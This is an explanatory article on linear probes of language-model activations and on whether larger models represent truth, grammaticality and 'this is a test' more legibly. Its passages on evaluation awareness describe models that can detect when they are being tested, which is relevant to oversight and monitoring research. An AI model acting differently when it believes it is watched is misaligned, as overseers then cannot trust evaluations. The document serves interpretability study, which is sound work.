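# Model size and how legibly language models represent abstract properties

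## Reading abstract properties from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. To do this, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, with one list for each piece of text at each stage of processing. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks arrive at their outputs, have found that they can often distinguish true statements from false ones, or grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, by applying a simple formula to one of these lists. Many report that the formulas work better on larger models. It is less clear whether size is the cause, because larger models are usually also better at the tasks involved and are often trained differently.

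### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." has eight tokens if each word is one token and the full stop is another. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width and is the same in every layer.

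Each layer changes the vectors in two steps. An attention module moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then transforms the vector at each token separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

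h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector after the attention step. The vector h(ℓ) at one token is that token's activation at layer ℓ. A model with 80 layers computes 640 activations for the eight tokens of the Tokyo sentence, and a researcher could look for a property in any of them.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment to find where a model might represent truth. They gave Meta's 13-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended in the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and called for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and measured how far the output moved from FALSE toward TRUE. Some of the influential activations were at the city's name, and others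 directly encoded the verdict. A third group was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and Marks and Tegmark went on to look for truth there. This location makes sense because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no activation before the end of the sentence can depend on all of it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. After "The city of Tokyo is in", most of the probability should fall on "Japan". Training adjusts the network to lower its loss, the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −ln p is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5.

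People usually state a model's size as its parameter count, the number of values that training adjusts. Depth (the number of layers) and width (d, the length of the activation) mostly determine this count. In the standard design, the attention module has four matrices of about d² entries each, and the MLP has two of about 4d² each if its inner layer is four times as wide as the activation, as is common. That comes to about 12d² per layer, so 32 layers of width 4,096 have about 6.4 billion parameters. Doubling the depth doubles the count and doubling the width quadruples it, so two models with equal parameter counts can have activations of quite different lengths. Capacity, meaning how much a network can store and compute, has no direct measure, so researchers approximate it by parameter count, width and depth.

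Comparisons across sizes usually rely on model families, sets of models that one developer releases under one name. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, examined 25 models from five families, including nine sizes of Pythia, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Models in a family are trained similarly but rarely identically, and a family can include models from different releases. The Llama group in that study, for example, combines two models from the 3.2 release with one from the 3.1 release. Since models also differ in depth, researchers often give a layer's position as relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, across 35 models, the layer from which one property was easiest to read had a median relative depth of 0.46, or about layer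 37 in an 80-layer model.

### Building a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If the score passes a cut-off, the probe predicts that the property is present. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who applied it to image-recognition networks. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used classifiers on activations to predict whether a statement is true, but critics soon found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not".

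A probe's weights also form a vector, so they define a direction in activation space. A toy model of width two shows how researchers find such a direction. Suppose a true statement adds (2, 0) to the activation and a false one adds (−2, 0). Suppose also that a statement about a well-known city adds (1, 1) and one about an obscure city adds (−1, −1).

| Statement | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Activation if the city feature is three times as strong | Difference-of-means score |
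|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, well-known city | (3, 1) | 12 | (5, 3) | 20 |
| True, obscure city | (1, −1) | 4 | (−1, −3) | −4 |
| False, well-known city | (−1, 1) | −4 | (1, 3) | 4 |
| False, obscure city | (−3, −1) | −12 | (−5, −3) | −20 |

The difference-of-means probe, also called a mass-mean probe, subtracts the average activation of the false statements, (−2, 0), from the average of the true ones, (2, 0). This gives it weights of (4, 0), which point in the direction in which truth shifts the activation. With a cut-off at zero, the probe classifies all four statements correctly while the city feature is weak. When that feature is three times as strong, the probe misclassifies two, because the city feature also changes the first entry of the activation.

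A trained probe starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the scores fit the labels. The usual technique is logistic regression, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes when the data are cleanly separable. Here that gives weights proportional to (1, −1). The city feature cancels out, so true statements score 2 and false ones −2, however strong that feature is. But the weights now point 45 degrees away from the direction that truth adds. Marks and Tegmark used a similar picture to argue that logistic regression can classify well and still miss the direction in which a model stores truth. For test data of the same kind as the training data, they correct the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary within a class.

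They also tested which probe's direction has more effect on the model. They added each direction to the activations of false statements and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change in output and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with both probes built on statements about cities and tested on Spanish translations, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55 respectively.

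In practice, the two methods can produce almost unrelated directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank competing instructions, built both kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Both separated the classes cleanly, but the cosine between their directions averaged only 0.07 across layers (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). Difference-of-means probes remain popular partly because they take little computation. For example, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) computes its direction from 203 pairs of prompts without gradient-based training.

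Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the last column of the table, the true statements score 20 and −4 and the false ones 4 and −20. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off at zero gives only 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

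A probe should be tested on examples that weren't used to fit it. Li and Kim fit each probe on 1,600 sentences and, when they evaluate it on the same dataset, use the remaining 400 or so. They repeat this 100 times with different samples, then repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels. They count a probe as successful only if it beats the shuffled version by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. Even this success shows only that the activation carries information about the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for a system to represent something. One is that the system carries information about it, and another is that the system can use that information.

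### What makes a property abstract

A property is abstract when no particular word or surface form determines whether a text has it. A text search can find the word "test", but whether the text is a test of the model depends on why someone wrote it. "My blood test came back, what does this cholesterol level mean?" contains the word but is an ordinary request. "A train travels 120 km in 90 minutes. What is its average speed? (A) 60 km/h (B) 80 km/h" is probably a test question, though it doesn't contain the word.

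Truth is abstract in the same way. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" have almost nothing in common except that both are false, and adding "not" after "is" makes either one true. Grammaticality is also abstract in this way. Li and Kim's material includes pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The second is ungrammatical because the verb doesn't agree with the noun, though "likes" would be correct after "This dog".

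Abstract properties tend to occur together with surface forms, and a probe may detect the surface form instead. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual contrast is between standard benchmark questions and requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Devbunova added chatbot requests rewritten in benchmark format, mostly as multiple-choice questions, and conversational prompts that stood in for tests without the format of a test. A probe trained on the usual contrast labelled 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests and none of the conversational prompts. A probe trained on all four groups labelled only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests and all of the conversational prompts.

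So a probe could separate purpose from format using the activations, once the training data required it. I would not rely heavily on the second result, though.

The probe's training data included examples from every group, and the conversational "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which a probe might detect from their style.

### Four claims about size

The most common claim is that probes score higher on larger models. These scores measure decodability (how well a probe predicts a property on unseen examples), which is the narrowest sense of legibility. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) built difference-of-means probes for "this is a test" on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that AUROC rose with size and concluded that capacity is "a key driver". *Decomposing and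 Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probe accuracy, averaged over six properties, was 0.63 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.85 at 14 billion and about 1.00 at 30 billion. A model of comparable size but different architecture reached only 0.74.

Higher probe scores do not establish that larger models organise a property more cleanly, for instance by using one direction for truth across topics and sentence forms. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements with "larger than" separated along one direction and those with "smaller than" along the opposite one, whereas in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated along a common direction. A probe built and tested on "larger than" alone could score equally well on both models. Loss may not reflect such differences either. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models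 Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* reports that, during training, Pythia models of width 2,048 or more kept an arrangement suited to prediction in their late layers, while models of width 1,024 or less gradually lost it even as their loss kept falling.

Only experiments with people can show whether they understand larger models more easily. A probe can find a direction that no one could describe in words, and a person may understand what a single feature does without being able to follow the rest of the network. Evidence from image models gives reason not to assume that understanding improves with capability. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how well people understood the features of several vision models and found that the models' performance on three benchmarks did not predict understanding.

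A stronger claim is that capacity affects legibility even when task performance is equal. Larger models usually do the task better, so a higher probe score may reflect only a better grasp of the task. Testing the claim would require comparing how easily the property can be read from models that differ in capacity but reach the same accuracy or loss. A property can be decodable even when a model performs poorly on the task. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), Mistral-7B chose the larger of two numbers written in different notations correctly 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, while a linear probe on its activations was right 96 per cent of the time. That result compares a model's answers with its own activations, so it does not show whether capacity affects legibility.

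*Before the Word* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for an effect of size. It conjectures that small models store an object and its name in strongly overlapping directions, an example of superposition, and that larger models can keep them apart. The paper acknowledges that size is confounded with model family, training data and numerical precision in its comparison. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how well a probe can read the quality of a model's decisions after removing what the model's output confidence already reveals. This correction removed an average of 57.7 per cent of the raw signal across 13 models. He attributes the remaining signal to architecture and training recipe rather than size.

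The answer matters to anyone who develops a method on small models and hopes to use it on large ones, a common practice because small models take less compute to run. *Before the Word*, for example, used a machine with 8 GB of memory, too little for models of 13 billion parameters. If capacity itself makes properties easier to read, a probe that fails on a small model may still work on a large one. If legibility depends on task performance instead, a small model that does the task well is a fair stand-in. If some kinds of legibility get worse with size, success on a small model gives false assurance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that interpretability found at small scale is not guaranteed to survive in deployed models. In its experiments, four measures of interpretability improved as training compute grew, and trends from small models predicted the loss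 of an 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11. However, those models were designed to be interpretable, unlike most deployed models.

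## What a probe score measures, and how model width affects it

Most comparisons of large and small models report only decodability, usually as accuracy or AUROC. For a continuous property, such as a city's latitude, the usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that the probe's predictions account for. A score can rise with model size for several reasons, some unrelated to how the model represents the property. Other measures help separate these reasons, though they sometimes rank the same activations in opposite orders.

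### Selectivity and description length

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its success may come from its own learning and not from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this part by giving the probe a second task that no language model could have learned. They worked with ELMo, a pre-transformer language model with two recurrent layers, and the real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for every distinct word and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. A probe can solve this only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined

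selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent respectively, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have got much of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6 per cent but the real score only to 97.2.

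Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word the same tag in every context, although a word such as "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it unlike the real task it is supposed to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports conflicting results from a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below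 its score on the real task. This gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had ranked the probe as the most selective.

A control is more informative when it tests for the specific shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263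 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, asked instead how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first batch of labels at full cost. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this until all the labels have arrived. The total number of bits is the online description length,

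L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in batch i + 1, given their activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of classes and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on batches 1 to i.

Encoding 1,600 yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 1,600 bits. Suppose a probe stays at chance for the first 100 examples, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. The remaining labels take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 328 bits. If a probe stays at chance for 800 examples and then does equally well, the total is about 922 bits, even though both probes reach the same final accuracy. A second version, the variational code, also transmits the probe, so its total includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and the bits needed to encode the labels given those weights.

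Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. At layer 0, which holds the word vectors before any context is added, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent). But the variational code was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267 kilobits).

Description length and selectivity also favour different layers in their results. Layer 2 is more selective, with a gap between real and control accuracy of 7.9 points compared with 5.6 at layer 1, but the real tags took only 85 kilobits at layer 1 compared with 103 at layer 2. Both measures can be right, because a tag may take few bits to learn from layer 1 precisely because the word is easy to recognise there. Selectivity is more relevant for an abstract property, which no particular word determines.

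### Transfer and causal use

Researchers measure transfer by fitting the probe on one dataset and computing its accuracy or AUROC on another that involves the same property but differs in topic or wording. A probe can do well on its own dataset but fail to transfer, as Devbunova's test-detection probe did when ordinary requests were in benchmark format.

A probe can also score near zero even though the activations contain a usable direction. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), another version of the paper on decision quality, scores a linear probe by the rank correlation between its output and the model's loss on each token, again after correcting for the model's confidence. In Qwen 2.5 3B, a probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.263 on Wikipedia and 0.190 on general web text, while a probe trained on the web text scored −0.021 there. Carmichael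 attributes the web-trained probe's low score to noisier training labels.

Causal use concerns the model's own computation. Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, as Barez and colleagues recount, but a model need not use everything that a probe can find. The basic test is the one Marks and Tegmark ran on false statements. If m is the model's preference for answering TRUE over FALSE, h the activation, v the probe's direction and α the strength with which they add it, then

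effect = [m(false, h + αv) − m(false, h)] / [m(true, h) − m(false, h)].

Their two directions in LLaMA-2-13B scored very differently on this scale, although the two kinds of probe generalised about equally well.

A model's performance and a probe's accuracy may also change at different rates. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B at different stages of training. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, further training raised the accuracy of the written answers by up to 54 points. The accuracy of a probe that read the answer before the model wrote anything rose by at most 12 points.

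### Random labels and model width

A wide activation gives a linear probe more weights to adjust, and with enough weights it can fit anything. Cover's theorem, which Thomas Cover published in 1965, gives the exact count. Take N points in d dimensions, with no d + 1 of them on a common hyperplane. There are 2ᴺ ways to give each point one of two labels, and a linear classifier with an adjustable cut-off can fit

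2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the four corners of a square the formula gives 14 of 16, and the two exceptions are the labellings that put opposite corners together.

Dividing the count by 2ᴺ gives the fraction of labellings that a linear classifier can fit. This equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Li and Kim used 1,600 training examples, which corresponds to 1,599 tosses. At width 4,096, the classifier can fit every labelling, because 1,599 tosses cannot produce more than 4,096 heads. At width 512, it can fit almost none, because the expected number of heads is about 800, with a standard deviation of 20. The fraction rises abruptly between these widths, from about 3 per cent at 760 to exactly half at 799 and 98 per cent at 840.

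Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model of width 4,096 represents the property, though it would be strong evidence of some regularity at width 512. Anyone who checked only whether a linear boundary separates the training data would conclude that larger models "represent" more properties, including random ones.

Held-out accuracy does not have this problem. If each test label is an independent coin toss, neither the training data nor the activation predicts it, so any rule is right half the time on average. With 400 test examples, accuracy will vary around 50 per cent with a standard error of 2.5 points, whatever the model's width. Experiments support this. In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Carmichael obtained a score of 0.292 with real labels and an average of 0.014 from ten probes trained on shuffled labels.

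Hewitt and Liang's control scores are far above chance only because the random labels are assigned to words and the same words recur in the test data. Datasets for abstract properties can have the same weakness. Suppose a dataset mentions 1,500 cities, its statements about any one city are mostly true or mostly false, and the same cities appear in the training and test sets. If an activation identifies the city, a linear probe can memorise arbitrary yes-or-no labels for about two cities per dimension. That is about 1,000 cities at width 512, which is too few, and over 8,000 at width 4,096, which is more than enough. The larger model would score higher on held-out statements without representing truth any better. Putting all statements about a city in either the training set or the test set removes this advantage.

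Extra width can also lower a held-out score. If the average activations of two classes lie two standard deviations apart, with independent noise of equal size in every entry, the best direction classifies 84 per cent of examples correctly. A difference-of-means probe estimates that direction from n examples, and each of the d dimensions adds some error to the estimate. The probe's accuracy is approximately Φ(1/√(1 + d/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the result for n = 1,600.

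| Width | Share of random labellings a linear classifier can fit | Held-out accuracy on random labels | Held-out accuracy on a real property of constant strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | about 10⁻⁴⁷ | 50% | 81% |
| 799 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 50% | 70% |

The probe scores 11 points lower on the wider model, although the property shifts both models' activations by exactly the same amount. On the wider model, the probe would need 12,800 training examples to match the 81 per cent it scores on the narrower one.

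Greater width improves probe accuracy when the added entries provide new evidence about the property. If each of the 4,096 entries were as informative as each of the 512, accuracy with 1,600 examples would be 99 per cent instead of 70 per cent.

Width can also raise a probe's score by making information that is already present linearly readable. Let a be 1 if a statement pairs a city with the right country and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The statement is true when exactly one of them is 1. An activation that contains only a and b determines whether the statement is true, but no linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones. If we add a third entry c that is 1 only when a and b are both 1, the score a + b − 2c equals 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one. A trained model might compute c because c is useful,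 but a wide layer with random weights also contains many combinations of its inputs, and some of them will resemble c by chance. A higher score on a wider model could therefore have either cause, and comparing it with the score on an untrained network of the same width helps to tell them apart.

### Training examples per dimension

Carmichael tested how many examples a probe needs in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a model of width 896. He trained the same kind of probe on seven amounts of text, from 150 to 1,000 tokens per dimension, or about 134,000 to 896,000 tokens in total. At 450 tokens per dimension or fewer, the score stayed between 0.145 and 0.153, close to 0.15, which he treats as no detectable signal. It rose to 0.215 at 600, 0.232 at 800 and 0.248 at 1,000.

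At 150 tokens per dimension, the low scores had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across repeated training runs from different starting weights. Such a small spread shows that the probe's results are consistent, but they may be consistently wrong because there is too little data.

A fixed training set puts wide models at a disadvantage. With 500,000 tokens, a model of width 896 gets 558 tokens per dimension, while one of width 5,120 gets 98. In Qwen 2.5 14B, whose width is 5,120, increasing the training set from 68 to 350 tokens per dimension raised the score from 0.194 to 0.214.

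Using the same number of examples per dimension for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Carmichael used 350 for most models and 600 for the smallest Qwen. At 350, the smallest model would have scored about 0.15, against 0.275 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and readers might have concluded that the signal emerges as models get larger. He infers that small models need more examples per dimension. But the detailed sweep covers only one width, and the score was still rising at the top of the sweep's range, so the threshold of 450 to 600 should not serve as a general rule.

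The number of training examples a probe needs also depends on how strongly the property shifts the activations. Li and Kim used 1,600 sentences, or 0.4 per dimension at width 4,096, and some of the probes for "this is a test" use 203 pairs of prompts. Token-by-token decision quality is a much weaker signal, so a probe for it should need more examples. Plotting the score against the number of training examples shows whether it has reached a plateau, which no fixed ratio of examples to dimensions can guarantee.

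### Picking the best of many layers

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the highest score. Deeper models offer more chances to be lucky. For a probe with no real signal, the standard error of the AUROC with n₁ positive and n₂ negative test items is

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)],

which is 0.029 for 200 against 200. If the layers' errors were independent, the expected best score would be 0.5 plus 0.029 times the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the excess over 0.5 shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The table shows the result for worthless probes.

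| Number of layers | Expected best AUROC, independent layers | Expected best AUROC, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.547 | 0.524 |
| 24 | 0.556 | 0.528 |
| 32 | 0.560 | 0.530 |
| 80 | 0.570 | 0.535 |

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and the right-hand column is probably closer to practice. The advantage of 80 layers over 12 is then about 0.01, which is far too small to produce the large differences between small and large models that some studies report, but could change the result of a close comparison. The effect grows quickly as the test set shrinks. With 20 items against 20, the best of 80 independent uninformative layers would average 0.72 and the best of 12 would average 0.65.

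Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its score on another removes the inflation. Carmichael tested his selected layers on separate data for 12 models. The scores differed from the originals by 4.3 per cent on average, and nine of the 12 were lower. In most of his models the choice of layer mattered little, because the scores of the three best layers differed by less than 0.015. The location of the best layer is meaningless when there is no signal, as in Llama 3.2 3B, where the best layer was layer 0 and no layer scored above 0.12.

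### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A probe score also depends on how much the text gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every score between two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can reach without the model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the distance between them. The quantity of interest is then

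share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

To test the idea, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, where he could calculate the ceiling and floor exactly. When he changed the simulation so that the studies carried less information about how much their true effects varied, a probe's R² for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the score fell because of the data and not because the representation got worse.

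He then computed floors for published probes on language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used linear probes to read the coordinates of places from Llama-2. For places in New York City, the R² was 0.22 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A predictor given only short character sequences from each place's name reached 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The smaller model scored below that range and the larger one within it, so the larger model's advantage may only reflect that it preserves more of the name, including borough names and street numbers, at the point where the probe is applied. For places around the world, the floor was 0.61, and the probes recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the headroom above it, a gain that character sequences cannot explain.

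The same test separates strong from weak evidence about truth. On Marks and Tegmark's statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier using only characters and words was right 97 to 99 per cent of the time, which left too little room for improvement to show any difference between model sizes. When Garg trained the text classifier on those statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent, while the published probes reached 97 per cent.

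These shares are approximate for language models, because Garg could not calculate most of the ceilings and set them to 1. A stronger text classifier might also raise the floors. A probe that scores below the floor may still detect something real, because the comparison only limits what we can conclude from the score. The floor is the same for every model that reads the same text, so it does not reduce the difference between two models' scores. It shows whether that difference lies in a range that the wording alone could produce.

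### Controls for a comparison across sizes

In a fair comparison, researchers give every model the same text and test items, with no city, template or other recurring element shared between training and test data. They increase the number of training examples until the score levels off at each model size, and report the whole curve of score against number of examples. They choose the layer on validation data, preferably from the same number of relative depths in every model, so that they try no more layers in an 80-layer network than in a 12-layer one. Error bars should come from resampling the test items as well as from retraining the probe.

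Reducing all activations to a common width may be a simpler remedy, but the usual methods can lose some of the signal the probe needs. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which activations vary most. In GPT-2, Carmichael found that the top ten of these directions captured only 3.7 per cent of the direction his probe used, so the reduction could remove the signal. A random projection favours no direction, but going from 4,096 entries to 512 keeps on average only an eighth of the signal's squared strength, which puts the wider model at a disadvantage.

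Training a probe on shuffled labels can reveal errors in the procedure, and a control task built around the likely shortcut can reveal memorisation. A text-only baseline and a transfer test help show whether the probe is relying on cues in the wording. Showing that a larger model uses the property more also requires intervening on the probe's direction at each model size.

The remaining control is an untrained network with the same width and depth as each trained model. This control can score almost as high as a trained network. Hewitt and Liang reached 96.3 per cent on part-of-speech tagging with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, against 96.6 per cent for the trained layer 2. Zhang and colleagues describe their untrained baseline as close to always guessing the most common answer, which was true on most of their tasks. On multiple-choice logic puzzles from one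 of their datasets, however, it scored between 35 and 57 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The trained model scored 89 to 100 per cent, so training clearly mattered, but part of its lead over guessing did not require training.

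## How probe accuracy changes with model size, property by property

Most of the studies below apply some of the controls just described, but none applies all of them. Together they cover models from about one million to 72 billion parameters. Whether probe accuracy rises or falls with model size depends on the property, and sometimes also on the layer and the test text.

### Grammar and word forms

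Li and Kim cover the widest range of sizes. The largest of their 25 models is a thousand times as big as the smallest. In their first experiment, they built a difference-of-means probe on LI-Adger, a set of about 4,000 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets that each contrast grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of one type. Using a separate test set meant the probe couldn't score well just by matching the templates of its training sentences. They used the last-layer activation at each sentence's final punctuation mark.

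The probe succeeded on nine of the 67 datasets (13.4 per cent) in Pythia-14M, the smallest model, and on 63 (94.0 per cent) in Qwen3-14B, the largest, when judged against shuffled labels. In every other model, it succeeded on at least 27. Success rates can exaggerate a trend, because a rise from 54 to 56 per cent accuracy is enough to turn a failure into a success. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes classified only 66.6 per cent of English sentences correctly.

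In a second experiment, Li and Kim used the 40 BLiMP datasets that mark the critical word, where the error becomes clear, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". They probed the word before it, the critical word and the final punctuation mark. They built a probe on each dataset and tested it on all 40, which gives 1,600 combinations per model. No model showed a signal before the critical word. At the final punctuation mark, the share of successful combinations ranged from 7.8 per cent in Pythia-14M to 94.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Parameter count accounted for 51.5 per cent of the variance between models at the critical word and 59.0 per cent at the final punctuation mark, equivalent to correlations of about 0.72 and 0.77.

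Differences other than size account for more than 40 per cent of the variance between the models, and the weakest and strongest models come from different families. The five models with the strongest signals, judged on success rate and accuracy together, have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. None of the Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models with 12 to 14 billion parameters made the top five. Size therefore seems to matter most at the lower end of the range.

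Probes that detect improbable sentences instead of ungrammatical ones are unlikely to explain the size trend. Li and Kim built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe that had learned probability would tend to get the test sentences wrong. The largest loss of accuracy in any model was 3.19 percentage points. They also removed each probe's component along the directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties, and success rates hardly changed. Both changes affected small models most, so correcting for these shortcuts slightly widens the difference between small and large models.

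Two other features of the design could skew the trend in opposite directions. The larger models did better even though every model got the same 1,600 training sentences, which puts wide models at a disadvantage. But Li and Kim used only the last layer, and smaller Pythia models gradually lose some of the structure in their late layers during training. Using a middle layer might raise the small models' scores and flatten the trend.

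Li and Kim also compared the probe's accuracy with the model's own. For each pair of sentences, they checked whether the probe gave the grammatical one a higher score and whether the model gave it a higher probability. The probe's accuracy minus the model's ranged from −13.4 to +6.89 percentage points and correlated at 0.791 with the logarithm of parameter count, so the probe's accuracy rose faster with size than the model's. This would fit with capacity helping legibility beyond its effect on performance. It could also happen if the model's accuracy was already high and had less room to improve.

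Model size has almost no effect on how accurately probes read word forms. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and for its lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. They used Hewitt and Liang's random word labels as a control. In English, a linear probe read inflection with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy at every layer of every model. Accuracy for lemmas was highest in the first layers, at 80 to 100 per cent, and fell in later ones. The same pattern appeared in all the models, although their training text ranged from 200 million to 18 trillion tokens.

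These results are compatible with a rising trend for grammaticality. Inflection is not an abstract property, because it is often visible in the word itself, as in the "-ed" of "walked". Probe accuracy for inflection already has little room to improve at 110 million parameters. By contrast, whether "likes" is grammatical depends on another word in the sentence. Li and Subramani's smallest model is also nearly eight times as large as Pythia-14M, where the grammar probes were weakest.

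### Topic and style in models below 35 million parameters

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained five models that are mostly smaller still, with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters. All five learned from the same collection of about two million short stories, with the same tokenizer and training settings. They therefore allow a cleaner comparison of sizes than most released model families, although width and depth both increase, from a width of 128 and four layers to a width of 512 and 12 layers.

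GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories from prompts that specified a topic, theme, style and narrative feature, and Finke and colleagues used these four choices as labels. Because each label applies to a whole story, their probe learns how to combine the activations of all the tokens and applies a linear classifier to the result. This makes it more flexible than a linear probe on a single activation.

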